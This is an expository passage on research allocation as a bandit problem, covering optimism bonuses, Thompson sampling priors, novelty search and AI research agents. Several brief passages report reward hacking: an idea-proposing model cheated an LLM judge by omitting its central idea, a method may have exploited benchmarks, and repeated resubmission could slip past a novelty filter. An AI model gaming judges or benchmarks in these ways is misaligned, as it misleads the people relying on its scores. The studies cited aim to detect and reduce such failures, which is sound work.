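Prior opinions matter a great deal in hiring, where a firm sees how applicants turn out only if it interviews them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied first-round interviews for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's human recruiters with two algorithms that predict from an application whether the applicant would receive and accept an offer. The supervised learning algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The other added an optimism bonus, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both algorithms updated their predictions as results came in.

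The bonus depended on an applicant's characteristics, because nobody can interview the same person a hundred times to reduce the uncertainty. An applicant with an unusual background got a large bonus, and the result reduced uncertainty about similar people. A research allocator could treat directions the same way, so that one experiment would reduce its uncertainty about a whole family of neglected directions. It could then do less testing of individual directions, if it had a sensible measure of which directions are alike.

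| Who selected | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| With an optimism bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The bonus changed who got an interview far more than it changed the quality of the selection. Compared with the recruiters, the algorithm with the bonus more than doubled both the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected and the rate of successful hires. Its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than that of the algorithm that did not explore. The study gives good evidence that exploration need not reduce hiring success much, but it does not show that exploration found better applicants than pure exploitation would have, at least over the period of the data.

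Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on past applications rather than in live hiring, and they had results only for people whom the recruiters had interviewed. The algorithms could learn only from those people too, which limits how far the exploring algorithm could correct its estimates for the kinds of applicants whom the recruiters always rejected. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways. They first looked only at interviewed applicants, then weighted those applicants to resemble the full pool. Finally, they used the company's random assignment of applications to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. The algorithms did better than the recruiters under all three methods, and the third also showed that marginal applicants with high bonus-adjusted scores had better hiring outcomes.

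Li and colleagues also compared the bonus with making the supervised algorithm fill demographic quotas, and the algorithm with the bonus selected better applicants. In another simulation, they changed some applicants' potential over time, and the exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively. This matters for research too, because a direction that was hopeless five years ago may no longer be.

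### Directions that are not on the list

None of these rules helps a direction that nobody has proposed. Yang and Cao acknowledge this limit in their own policy, since searching more efficiently will not find a solution that the language model cannot propose.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, put this into the mathematics of regret. They start from a version of the bandit problem with an unlimited number of options, where the allocator draws new options from a "reservoir". In their system the reservoir is a language model that proposes designs. They split the loss on each experiment into

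[best possible payoff − best payoff within reach] + [best payoff within reach − payoff of the chosen design].

The first bracket is the discovery gap, and an optimism bonus affects only the second bracket. In the earlier example, direction C would yield 0.9, but nobody proposes it. An allocator that funds A loses 0.6 per experiment, 0.3 because C is missing and 0.3 because it chose A over B. UCB1 would gradually remove the second loss but not the first.

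They call their analysis a missing-mass argument. Missing mass is the total probability of everything a random source could produce but hasn't yet. If a language model has a one in a thousand chance of proposing C each time, there is a 37% chance that C will still be missing after 1,000 independent proposals. The regret bound uses the distance between the best design and the nearest design within reach, rather than an estimate of the missing mass, and adds a penalty when the model rarely proposes the designs that score highest with the bonus. The penalty matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so C may be within reach mathematically and still never turn up.

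Their experiments support treating the two problems separately. In one, a language model repeatedly modified a program that trains a small AI model, and a statistical model predicted each modification's result and estimated the prediction's uncertainty. Selecting modifications with an optimism bonus did about as well early on as selecting them by predicted score alone, and ended with a better result. The system also did worse when the experimenters stopped it from adding new kinds of feature to the statistical model during the search, so choosing well among familiar kinds of change was not enough.

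The classic tool for estimating how much is missing is the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of draws that are the only one of their kind. If 15 of 100 proposals are one of a kind, the next has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows why this is a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. The estimate covers everything absent from the current batch, including worthless ideas and ideas that earlier batches had already found. It also describes only what this particular model is likely to produce. A low estimate means that the model has begun to repeat itself, but a great deal may still be left to find.

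The list can also shrink. Avestimehr and colleagues model an AI whose developers keep retraining it on the results they accept. In their model, each round raises the log odds of the rewarded kind of idea. If the increase is 0.5 per round, a rewarded idea that starts out as likely as an unrewarded one becomes about 150 times as likely after ten rounds. Tying each update to a fixed original model limits the distortion, and with a tie of strength 0.5 the factor would never exceed about 2.7. This preserves the original model's variety but doesn't add to it, so new options have to come from elsewhere, such as human experts or a search procedure with a wider range.

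A longer list can also waste experiments. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries are by definition absent from a model's training data and so must come from the missing mass, which also contains falsehoods. It derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to these falsehoods. If most additions to the list are barren, an optimism bonus will spend experiments on them, as it did with the twenty barren directions. UCB1 tries every new option once before it returns to any old one, so if an AI never ran out of proposals, UCB1 would never go back to a good direction. The allocator therefore has to decide which proposals to admit before it has any results from them.

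## Can Thompson sampling revive a direction the AI has written off?

Thompson sampling can revive a direction that the allocator doubts, but the firmer the doubt, the longer this takes. It starts from the allocator's prior and explores only as much as the allocator is unsure, whereas UCB1 ignores the prior and tests everything on the list. William R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933, in what was probably the first paper on bandit problems.

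Suppose that each experiment either gives a useful result or doesn't. The allocator can then describe its belief about a direction's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average of the curve is a/(a + b), and the curve gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1,1) is flat, which means that the allocator considers every success rate equally likely. For each decision, the allocator takes three steps:

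1. It draws one random success rate from its belief about each direction.
2. It funds the direction with the highest draw.
3. It adds 1 to that direction's a if the experiment gives a useful result, and 1 to its b if not.

A direction's chance of getting the next experiment therefore equals the allocator's current probability that it is the best one. A direction with few results has a wide curve, which sometimes produces a high draw, so it needs no bonus. The curve narrows as results come in, so exploration fades without tuning, and the only setting to choose is the prior.

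### How long a doubted direction waits

Suppose again that direction A has a known success rate of 30% and that the allocator has doubts about direction B. If its belief about B's success rate is Beta(1, b), the chance that a draw for B exceeds 0.3 is 0.7^b.

| Belief about B | Average | Chance that B gets the next experiment | Chance after one success | Chance after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
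| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 70% | 91% | 49% |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.20 | 24% | 53% | 17% |
| Beta(1,19) | 0.05 | 0.11% | 0.76% | 0.08% |

An allocator that always funded the direction with the best average would never test B under either of the lower two beliefs. With Beta(1,4), Thompson sampling tests B after about four decisions on average, and a single success makes B slightly more likely than A to get the next experiment. If B is barren, it gets about 13 of the first 1,000 experiments, and the allocator loses about four useful results.

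Beta(1,19) is the belief that an allocator with a flat prior would hold after B failed 18 times in a row. With this belief, the first test of B comes after about 880 decisions on average. The allocator hasn't ruled B out, but a research programme that makes 100 funding decisions has an 89% chance of never testing it. Even if the first test succeeds, the next one is about 130 decisions away.

### What a bad prior can cost

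Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out the worst case for two directions and two hypotheses about their payoffs. Let p be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. When p is small, the worst-case regret after T decisions grows in proportion to

√(T/p).

The problem that shows this is much like the example above. Direction A succeeds half the time under both hypotheses, so the allocator learns nothing from A's results. Direction B's success rate is higher than A's by a small amount Δ under the true hypothesis and lower by Δ under the false one. Thompson sampling at first funds B with probability p, so tests of B are about 1/p decisions apart. Telling the hypotheses apart takes roughly 1/Δ² tests, and therefore about 1/(pΔ²) decisions. If Δ is about 1/√(pT), this takes the whole programme of T decisions. The allocator loses Δ on most of those decisions,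 for a total loss of about √(T/p).

Reducing p from 1 to 0.01 multiplies this expression by ten. The comparison is slightly inaccurate for the good case, because when p is close to 1 a different bound applies, √((1 − p)T), which falls to zero as the allocator becomes certain of the truth. If p is exactly zero, the allocator can't recover, because Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a measure of how well it predicts the results, and the product is zero whatever the results are. The allocator then has only false hypotheses to choose from. Dai and colleagues argue that when there are many of these, beliefs will usually settle on one or a few rather than keep moving among them all.

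Liu and Li's proof also implies that a low starting probability is a greater danger to a good direction than misleading results. They show that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's current probability stays the same on average as results arrive, so this probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. Misleading results are therefore unlikely to turn mild doubt about a good direction into very strong doubt, provided the true hypothesis is among those being considered.

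Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, had earlier proved that for any prior, regret with K directions is at most 14√(TK) when averaged over possible worlds in proportion to their prior probability. This bound is compatible with the results above, though it seems to contradict them, because the average can stay low even when regret is high in an unlikely world. A world with a prior probability of 0.01 makes up 1% of the average, so even if regret there is ten times √T, it adds only 0.1√T. Liu and Li study the regret of an allocator that is actually in that world.

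The average is reassuring only if the prior is right, as with the far-sighted allocator earlier. If one in five of the directions that an allocator rates at 1% is good, Bubeck and Liu's bound doesn't cover the loss.

### When a language model supplies the beliefs

A language model can estimate how promising a direction is from a written description, before anyone runs an experiment. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, show how to use a model's predictions for Thompson sampling without writing down a prior. For each direction, the model generates all the missing results one at a time, basing each on the description, the results so far and those it has already generated. The allocator funds the direction with the best average in the completed record, then discards the generated results. The model generates new ones for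 the next decision.

Generating the results in sequence is essential. A fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but one toss reveals everything about the second coin and almost nothing about the first. When Cai and colleagues generated only one result per direction, the allocator treated noise as uncertainty and never stopped exploring. When they generated many results independently of one another, averaging removed the uncertainty along with the noise, and the allocator funded the direction it currently rated highest.

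They prove that the average regret per decision is at most

√(K ln K / 2T) + √(K·D / 2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true spread of success rates, among directions with a given description, and the spread that the model expects. The first term shrinks as the programme gets longer, but the second doesn't. Suppose there are two directions, each with a 20% chance of being good, and the model puts the chance at 10%. The second term is then about 0.21 useful results per decision. That is only an upper limit, and an allocator with so mild a bias would usually test both directions and correct itself.

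Cai and colleagues also give an example in which the loss does persist. A safe direction succeeds half the time. A risky one is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%, but the model's prior gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of planned decisions. With 1,000 decisions, that probability is one in a million, so the allocator has at most about a 0.1% chance of ever testing the risky direction, and it loses an average of about 0.125 useful results per decision. The example is extreme because this probability shrinks as the planned programme gets longer. If it stayed fixed, the data would eventually overcome the prior, which is why older guarantees for Thompson sampling look more favourable.

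This mechanism is also the main attraction of using a language model, because an allocator with hundreds of candidates and little time needs to skip most of them. A direction whose probability of being best is below 1/T gets less than one of the T tests on average. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues with data from Microsoft's news service, the allocator chose among ten articles at a time, and the versions that used the headlines had the lowest regret. The gain over a flat prior that ignored the headlines was modest. The researchers had trained the model on clicks from thousands of earlier articles. No laboratory has thousands of finished research directions to learn from, and the directions a laboratory has rejected have no results.

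Without such data, a developer can ask a model for an estimate and decide how much weight to give it. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 how likely readers of a web-comic service were to click on particular comments, and counted each answer as 40 observations. In a live test, these priors helped most where there was little feedback. Lee and colleagues chose 40 to make the effect visible. The median comment was shown only 12 times a week, so the model's estimate still had about 77% of the weight after a week.

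Direction B's chance of being chosen would depend heavily on that weight. If a model put B's success rate at 10% and the allocator counted this estimate as 40 observations, B would have a 0.2% chance of getting the next experiment and would wait about 500 decisions for one. If the allocator counted the same estimate as four observations, the chance would be 17%.

An imperfect prior is often better than none. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that learns which language model should handle each request. Its median regret was 78.2 without a prior and about 60 with a prior based on a single benchmark that did not represent the system's usual traffic. Only priors that ranked the models in reverse order were worse than no prior, and they did more harm the stronger they were. An allocator that has written off its best direction has this harmful kind of prior.

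The wording of the prompt can also turn a helpful prior into a harmful one. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) found in its experiments that a badly framed prompt raised regret above that of an algorithm with no language model, even though the model had relevant knowledge. The paper proposes giving the model's predictions less weight if they are poorly calibrated, and reducing that weight further as real data accumulate. This is hard to apply to a neglected direction because there are no results to compare with the predictions.

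### Agents that sample from their own beliefs

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had language models carry out the steps of Thompson sampling in words. One model draws a plausible hypothesis from a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. A second acts as if the hypothesis were true, and a third revises the summary afterwards. The summary replaces the exact probabilities. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes this as giving up statistical rigour to make the method practical.

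They first tried a bandit problem with five options, one of which succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%. The results depended heavily on the first model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 1, the hypotheses in many runs favoured the option with the most successes so far, so the agent explored very little. At 1.2, the agent did better than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 decisions, though they ran it only 20 times. Temperature is a crude way to control exploration because it adds randomness regardless of how much the agent has learned. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that temperature can make this kind of sampling unstable when results are noisy or there are many options.

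A customer service task came closer to the case of a direction the AI has written off. The agent had 20 turns to diagnose and solve a customer's problem, starting from a list of likely causes and their probabilities from GPT-4o. Sometimes the list left out the true cause, which gave it a prior probability of zero. Arumugam and Griffiths then told GPT-4o to include the true cause but let it choose the probability. With that change, the agent did far better than three other designs, none of which had done significantly better than it with the original list. The sampling therefore seems to have worked well, and the prior was the weak point. A research allocator can't be fixed the same way, because nobody can tell it which missing direction is the good one.

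In another test, the agent could collect a reward of 0.005 where it started or make the difficult swim upstream for a reward of 1. Reflexion, an agent that writes advice to itself after each attempt, stopped trying to swim upstream and kept collecting the small reward. The Thompson sampling agent failed with GPT-4o, which couldn't keep track of everything it had learned, but matched the conventional algorithm with the reasoning model o1-mini. Its planning failed again on a longer river. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably plan better.

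Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, gradually train the model itself to propose each candidate with roughly the probability that the candidate is the best. They tested this on protein design, quantum circuits and answers to common questions. Training starts from the probabilities the model already assigns, so a candidate it would almost never propose is unlikely to be tried until results from similar candidates raise its probability.

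### Flatter priors and minimum probabilities

The simplest repair is to start the allocator with a less confident prior. Replacing Beta(1,19) with Beta(1,4) cuts the average wait for B from 880 decisions to four. But the allocator has no way to identify which low priors are wrong, so it has to weaken all of them. Suppose the list holds A and twenty barren directions. If each barren direction starts at Beta(1,19), together they would get about 20 of the first 1,000 experiments. Starting them at Beta(1,4) would raise that to roughly 240 and produce about 66 fewer useful results.

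The allocator can instead keep most of the original opinion and mix in some doubt about it. If it gives 90% of the weight to Beta(1,19) and 10% to a flat belief, B has a 7% chance of getting the next experiment. One success would raise this to 48%, because a success is much more likely under the flat belief and so shifts weight toward it. If B is barren, it gets about six of the first 1,000 experiments, half as many as with Beta(1,4).

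Too much doubt also leads to worse choices, especially if it never fades. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated an allocator whose prior ranked two options in the wrong order. They compared exact Thompson sampling with versions that drew from curves 4.5 times too wide or less than a third of the correct width. Over 100 decisions, both versions had more regret than the exact one. The narrow version mostly chose the worse option, and the wide version kept exploring after it had enough evidence to stop.

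The other repair is to guarantee every direction a minimum chance of selection. Phan and colleagues prove that occasional random choices make regret grow more slowly than the number of decisions, even if badly distorted beliefs lead the allocator to explore too little. The probability of a random choice can fall towards zero, as long as the expected number of random choices grows without limit. A probability of 1/t at decision t meets this condition, but it produces on average only seven or eight random experiments in the first 1,000 decisions, or about one for every three directions on a list of 21. The proof also doesn't cover distortions that keep sending the allocator back to worse options.

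A fixed minimum chance of selection gets B tested sooner. If that minimum is 2%, B's first test comes within about 50 decisions on average. But the minimum doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to raise the allocator's estimate. If B really succeeds 60% of the time, an allocator that starts from Beta(1,19) needs about 17 tests before its average estimate for B passes 0.3, which could take most of 850 decisions. Starting from Beta(1,4), two tests would usually be enough. The minimum also uses more of the budget as the list of doubted directions grows. With twenty such directions, a 2% minimum for each takes 40% of the budget while it is in force.

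## Does rewarding novelty find better research?

Optimism bonuses and Thompson sampling both judge a direction by how good its results might be. A pure novelty reward ignores this, so it doesn't penalize directions that seem unpromising. There is good evidence that novelty rewards work in simulated mazes, but much less that they work in research.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that measuring progress towards a goal can steer a search away from it. They call problems where this happens deceptive. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person first has to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards, so a search that rewarded only visible progress would discard that step.

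Their alternative, novelty search, scores a candidate x by its average distance from the k most similar results so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest result and dist is a measure of difference that the experimenter chooses. With k = 3, a candidate whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 scores 2, and one whose nearest neighbours are at 10, 20 and 30 scores 20. The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive of results that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to go back to places it has already visited and collect credit for them again.

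Lehman and Stanley tested rewarding novelty on simulated robots that had to find their way through two mazes, both with dead ends close to the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred the small neural networks that steered the robots. One version of the algorithm favoured robots that finished nearest the goal. Another favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished, judged by the 15 nearest finishing points. A third selected robots at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

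| What the algorithm selected for | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average, while selecting for closeness to the goal needed 56,334. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than chance. Two-legged robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for robots selected for distance. Novelty search was less reliable on harder mazes, though. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved the original hard maze 48 times at its best setting, but solved two harder mazes only 39 and 24 times.

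An allocator would find novelty search harder to use than Lehman and Stanley did. Their successful runs on the hard maze took an average of 35,109 robots, and few laboratories can run that many experiments. They also measured the novelty of results, meaning where each robot ended up. An allocator deciding which proposals to fund has no results yet and can judge only the novelty of the plan. Finally, novelty search never uses the goal to guide its choices, but somebody still has to recognise a success. Lehman and Stanley could check at once whether a robot had reached the goal, while an allocator may not be able to judge a research result as quickly.

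Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective. Novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest refining its most promising results with ordinary objective-based search.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods build a test of quality into the search. The standard one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features that distinguish kinds of solution and divides the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best solution found so far whose features fall within its intervals. At every step the algorithm picks a stored solution, alters it and tests the result. It stores the new solution if the matching cell is empty or if the new solution is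 better than the one already there.

*DEI* (2026) applies this to small programs that compete inside a computer's memory. One feature is how much of the memory a program touches, and the other combines its length with how long it survives. A short-lived program that touches much of the memory therefore doesn't have to beat a long-lived one that touches little of it.

In the running example, direction B's best result would keep its place even if everything in direction A scored higher, because B's results would compete only with each other. B's share of the experiments would depend on how the user drew the grid. If the grid had nine cells for varieties of A and one for B, and the algorithm picked cells at random, B would get a tenth of the experiments.

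### A novelty filter for AI researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a novelty requirement on AI agents doing real experiments. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to find ways to train one undesirable behaviour out of small language models. An agent would propose a training method, use about half an hour of computing time to test it and receive a score from a set of benchmarks. The agents then tried to raise that score.

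Left to themselves, the agents mostly followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, about 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, meaning harmful or covert actions taken for an unnecessary advantage, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

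Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for these two behaviours with one change. An agent could train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated the proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The rating reflects whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the method. The threshold excluded most solid but incremental work, which belongs between 41 and 60 on this scale. Each rejection used up one iteration, but the agent could resubmit as often as it liked.

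| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with filter | Better | About the same |
| Behavioural audit with filter | Worse | Much better |

In an audit independent of the search, another model invented new scenarios to provoke the behaviour, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and graded the worst thing the trained model did. The novel method was far safer than the unfiltered one on power seeking at every conversation length, but on sycophancy it was worse than the unfiltered method and only slightly better than no training.

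The benchmarks alone suggest that the filter helped with sycophancy and made no difference to power seeking, but the audit suggests the opposite in both cases. The results for sycophancy may differ because the unusual method exploited something particular to the benchmarks, but the experiment cannot show whether it did.

For each behaviour, the experiment appears to compare only one filtered run with one unfiltered run. Differences this size could come from luck in a single search, and Chen and colleagues describe another of their single-run comparisons as merely suggestive. The experiment does show that agents can get past a demanding novelty filter and still find methods that score well.

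Unlimited resubmission could have let ordinary ideas through. If a method deserves a rating of 50 and the judge's ratings vary around that with a standard deviation of 8, it has about an 11% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 67% chance of passing at least once in ten. The winners' ratings of 64 and 66 make this explanation less likely, provided that Chen and colleagues rated them as they rated other ideas, by averaging six judgments from three models. But all three were Claude models, like the agents, and may share the agents' blind spots.

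### Training a model to be original

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write more original research proposals, whereas a filter leaves the proposing model unchanged. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses. Their system starts from the title of a grant awarded by the US National Science Foundation and takes up to five steps. At each step, it can search for papers, simulate a debate with other researchers, or reverse an assumption, and it chooses how adventurous the step should be.

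The reward for a finished proposal is

R = (precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3,

where precedence is distance from earlier work. Novelty therefore makes up only a third of the reward, but it can compensate for weakness elsewhere. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a proposal with 0.9 for precedence, 0.2 for feasibility and 0.7 for relevance earns 0.6, the same as one with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. To limit this, the system takes the feasibility of the least feasible part of the plan instead of the average.

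A proposal succeeded if a language model judged it better than a reference proposal. The references stood in for the real grant applications, which are not public. Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reconstruct each application from the project's abstract, its final report and related papers. One judge predicted which of the two proposals would have more citation impact, and another decided which was more original, given the most similar published papers.

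| Model | Wins on predicted citations | Wins on originality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to vary only its randomness | 11.5% | 19.8% |
| Night Science, 8B | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| Night Science, 8B, with rewards for individual steps | 26.2% | 61.6% |

The gain in originality is the less informative of the two because the training reward and the test both used a model to compare proposals with retrieved papers. Predicted citations were not part of the reward, so the rise in win rate from 0.5% to 29.9% is better evidence that the proposals improved. The trained model still lost about 70% of the comparisons on predicted citations, and nobody carried out any of the proposals.

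Rewarding individual steps for exploring new ground and contributing to the final proposal made the results more original but reduced their predicted impact. It also made the proposals less varied. Kargupta and colleagues sorted them into seven kinds of research idea and measured how evenly they were spread, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The main version of Night Science scored 0.94, the version that rewarded steps 0.85, and the untrained model 0.74. Proposals can therefore become more original and also more alike, as Tang and Yang found with prompts that demanded novelty.

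### Rewarding changes of mind

A proposal can differ from everything in the literature and still teach the allocator nothing. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards experiments whose results change the AI's estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. The system, built with the Allen Institute for AI, receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and examines the result.

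To measure its belief, the system asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. If the model says yes k times out of n beforehand and m times out of n afterwards, its belief goes from

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) to Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m).

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two curves, so it is larger the more the belief has moved. The system counts a discovery only if the average belief also crosses 50%. Suppose eight of the model's ten answers are yes before the test and only one of ten is yes afterwards. The average belief falls from 75% to 45%, so the system counts a discovery. With three yes answers afterwards, the average would fall only to 55% and stay above the threshold.

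The search uses the optimism bonus for trees described earlier, with a reward of 1 for each discovery and 0 for anything else. This reward is close to what an allocator in a self-confirming equilibrium needs, because it goes to evidence that the allocator's beliefs were wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues measured success by the number of distinct hypotheses whose results changed the model's belief about them in 500 tests. Across 21 datasets in fields such as biology and economics, the system found 5 to 29% more of these than other search methods using the same reward, and it found the most on 17 datasets. People with graduate training in science and engineering also rated hypotheses from four of the datasets. The raters were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise as the reward, compared with 11%, 15% and 21% when the reward was the model's own rating of whether a hypothesis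 was surprising, interesting or useful, respectively.

That is a large advantage, but only in surprise. In the same study, human ratings for usefulness averaged 0.79 with Bayesian surprise and between 0.78 and 0.80 with the other rewards. Ratings for interest were equally close. The experiments were also analyses of existing data that needed few resources, so the system could run hundreds of uninformative tests.

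### What goes wrong, and the replies

The easiest way to be novel is to act randomly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that some novelty rewards for language models count unusual wording as exploration even when it isn't, so a model can raise its score by writing incoherently. Lehman and Stanley saw something similar when they removed two outer walls from their hard maze. Robots could then be novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs.

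Defenders of novelty rewards can reply that selecting for closeness to the goal solved the same task in only 2 of 100 runs, so the objective was no better a guide. Lehman and Stanley's remedy is a minimal criterion, which a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. The feasibility and relevance scores in Night Science serve a similar purpose. So did the benchmarks in the filter experiment, where a novel but useless method could not win. Kargupta and colleagues' results suggest that useful originality takes more than randomness, since training a model to vary only its randomness produced much smaller gains. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that balancing a novelty reward against the main objective takes careful tuning.

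Random noise can also register as Bayesian surprise. If a model answered at random ten times before a test and ten times after it, its average belief would meet the condition for a discovery about 39% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues can answer that after a sound experiment the model's answers should no longer be random, and human checkers found about 98% of a sample of their experiments valid. Requiring a larger change in belief would filter out more of the noise.

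A proposal can also describe an old mechanism in new words. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a model to propose scientific ideas that a language model then judges. The researchers tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge and saw many forms of cheating. In one, the proposal left out its central idea and led the judge to fill it in while reasoning.

Researchers usually respond by making the judge stricter. Chen and colleagues told their judge to score only the core training mechanism, ignore complexity and standard components, and name the papers it had used for comparison. *NanoResearch* (2026) uses a similar rubric that marks down trivial changes such as swapping the underlying model. *Debate as Reward* has several models discuss each proposal before scoring it.

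Stricter instructions may not be enough to make a model a reliable judge of novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges and found that their verdicts varied widely with the model, the prompt and the format of the idea. A judge that was stable on human-written ideas could become unstable on AI-written ones. According to *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), judges tend to find some novelty even where there is none, and mostly give scores of 3 or 4 out of 5. That would be a serious problem for a filter, which has to separate unusual ideas from ordinary ones. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) offers a partial fix, which is to read a judgment of novelty from the model's internal activity while it reasons and base the final answer on that judgment. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong baselines on machine learning ideas, but it requires access to the model's internals,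 which outside users of closed models don't have.

Even a perfectly reliable novelty score depends on what the designer chooses to compare. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this choice the most challenging part of novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots in different corridors looked identical if they were equally far from the goal, so reaching a new corridor might earn nothing. Embedding distance has the same weakness, since it would give direction B little credit if B were an unpopular approach to a familiar topic.

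A rough measure of novelty can be enough if it preserves the right differences. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into just 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, novelty search still found the goal, though it took about three times as long. Recording each robot's position 200 times instead of once did not significantly harm the search. Rough measures are more of a problem for MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions into a grid of cells. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) notes that MAP-Elites struggles when the range of possible features is unbounded, has gaps or has many dimensions, all of which probably apply to research. The paper proposes a different way of deciding which solutions compete with one another.

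Bayesian surprise avoids the problem by comparing the allocator's beliefs before and after an experiment instead of comparing proposals. A success in a direction that the allocator had judged unpromising could earn the reward even if the proposal looked ordinary. But the reward arrives only after the experiment has run, so it gives the allocator no reason to choose B the first time unless the allocator already expects to be wrong.

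## Does making agents start in different places help?

Assigning starting points gets around the problem of the first test, because an agent assigned to direction B tests it whatever the allocator expects from it. Two Anthropic studies tried this in 2026 and got different results. In April, a team whose agents each had their own direction did much better than a team without directions. In August, a larger experiment found no clear benefit from different starting ideas, apparently because the agents soon converged on the same kind of method.

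### Nine agents with vague directions

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies people would prefer. The strong model learned from the weak teacher's labels, which contained many mistakes.

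The score was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak teacher, and c is the accuracy it would reach after training on correct labels. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

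The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in teams of nine. Each agent had its own workspace but shared findings and code with the others. In one team, every agent got a different, deliberately vague direction, while the other team got none. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was told to reweight the training data.

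The directed team reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of work in total across the agents and cost about $18,000. The undirected team improved more slowly and ended at almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.7.

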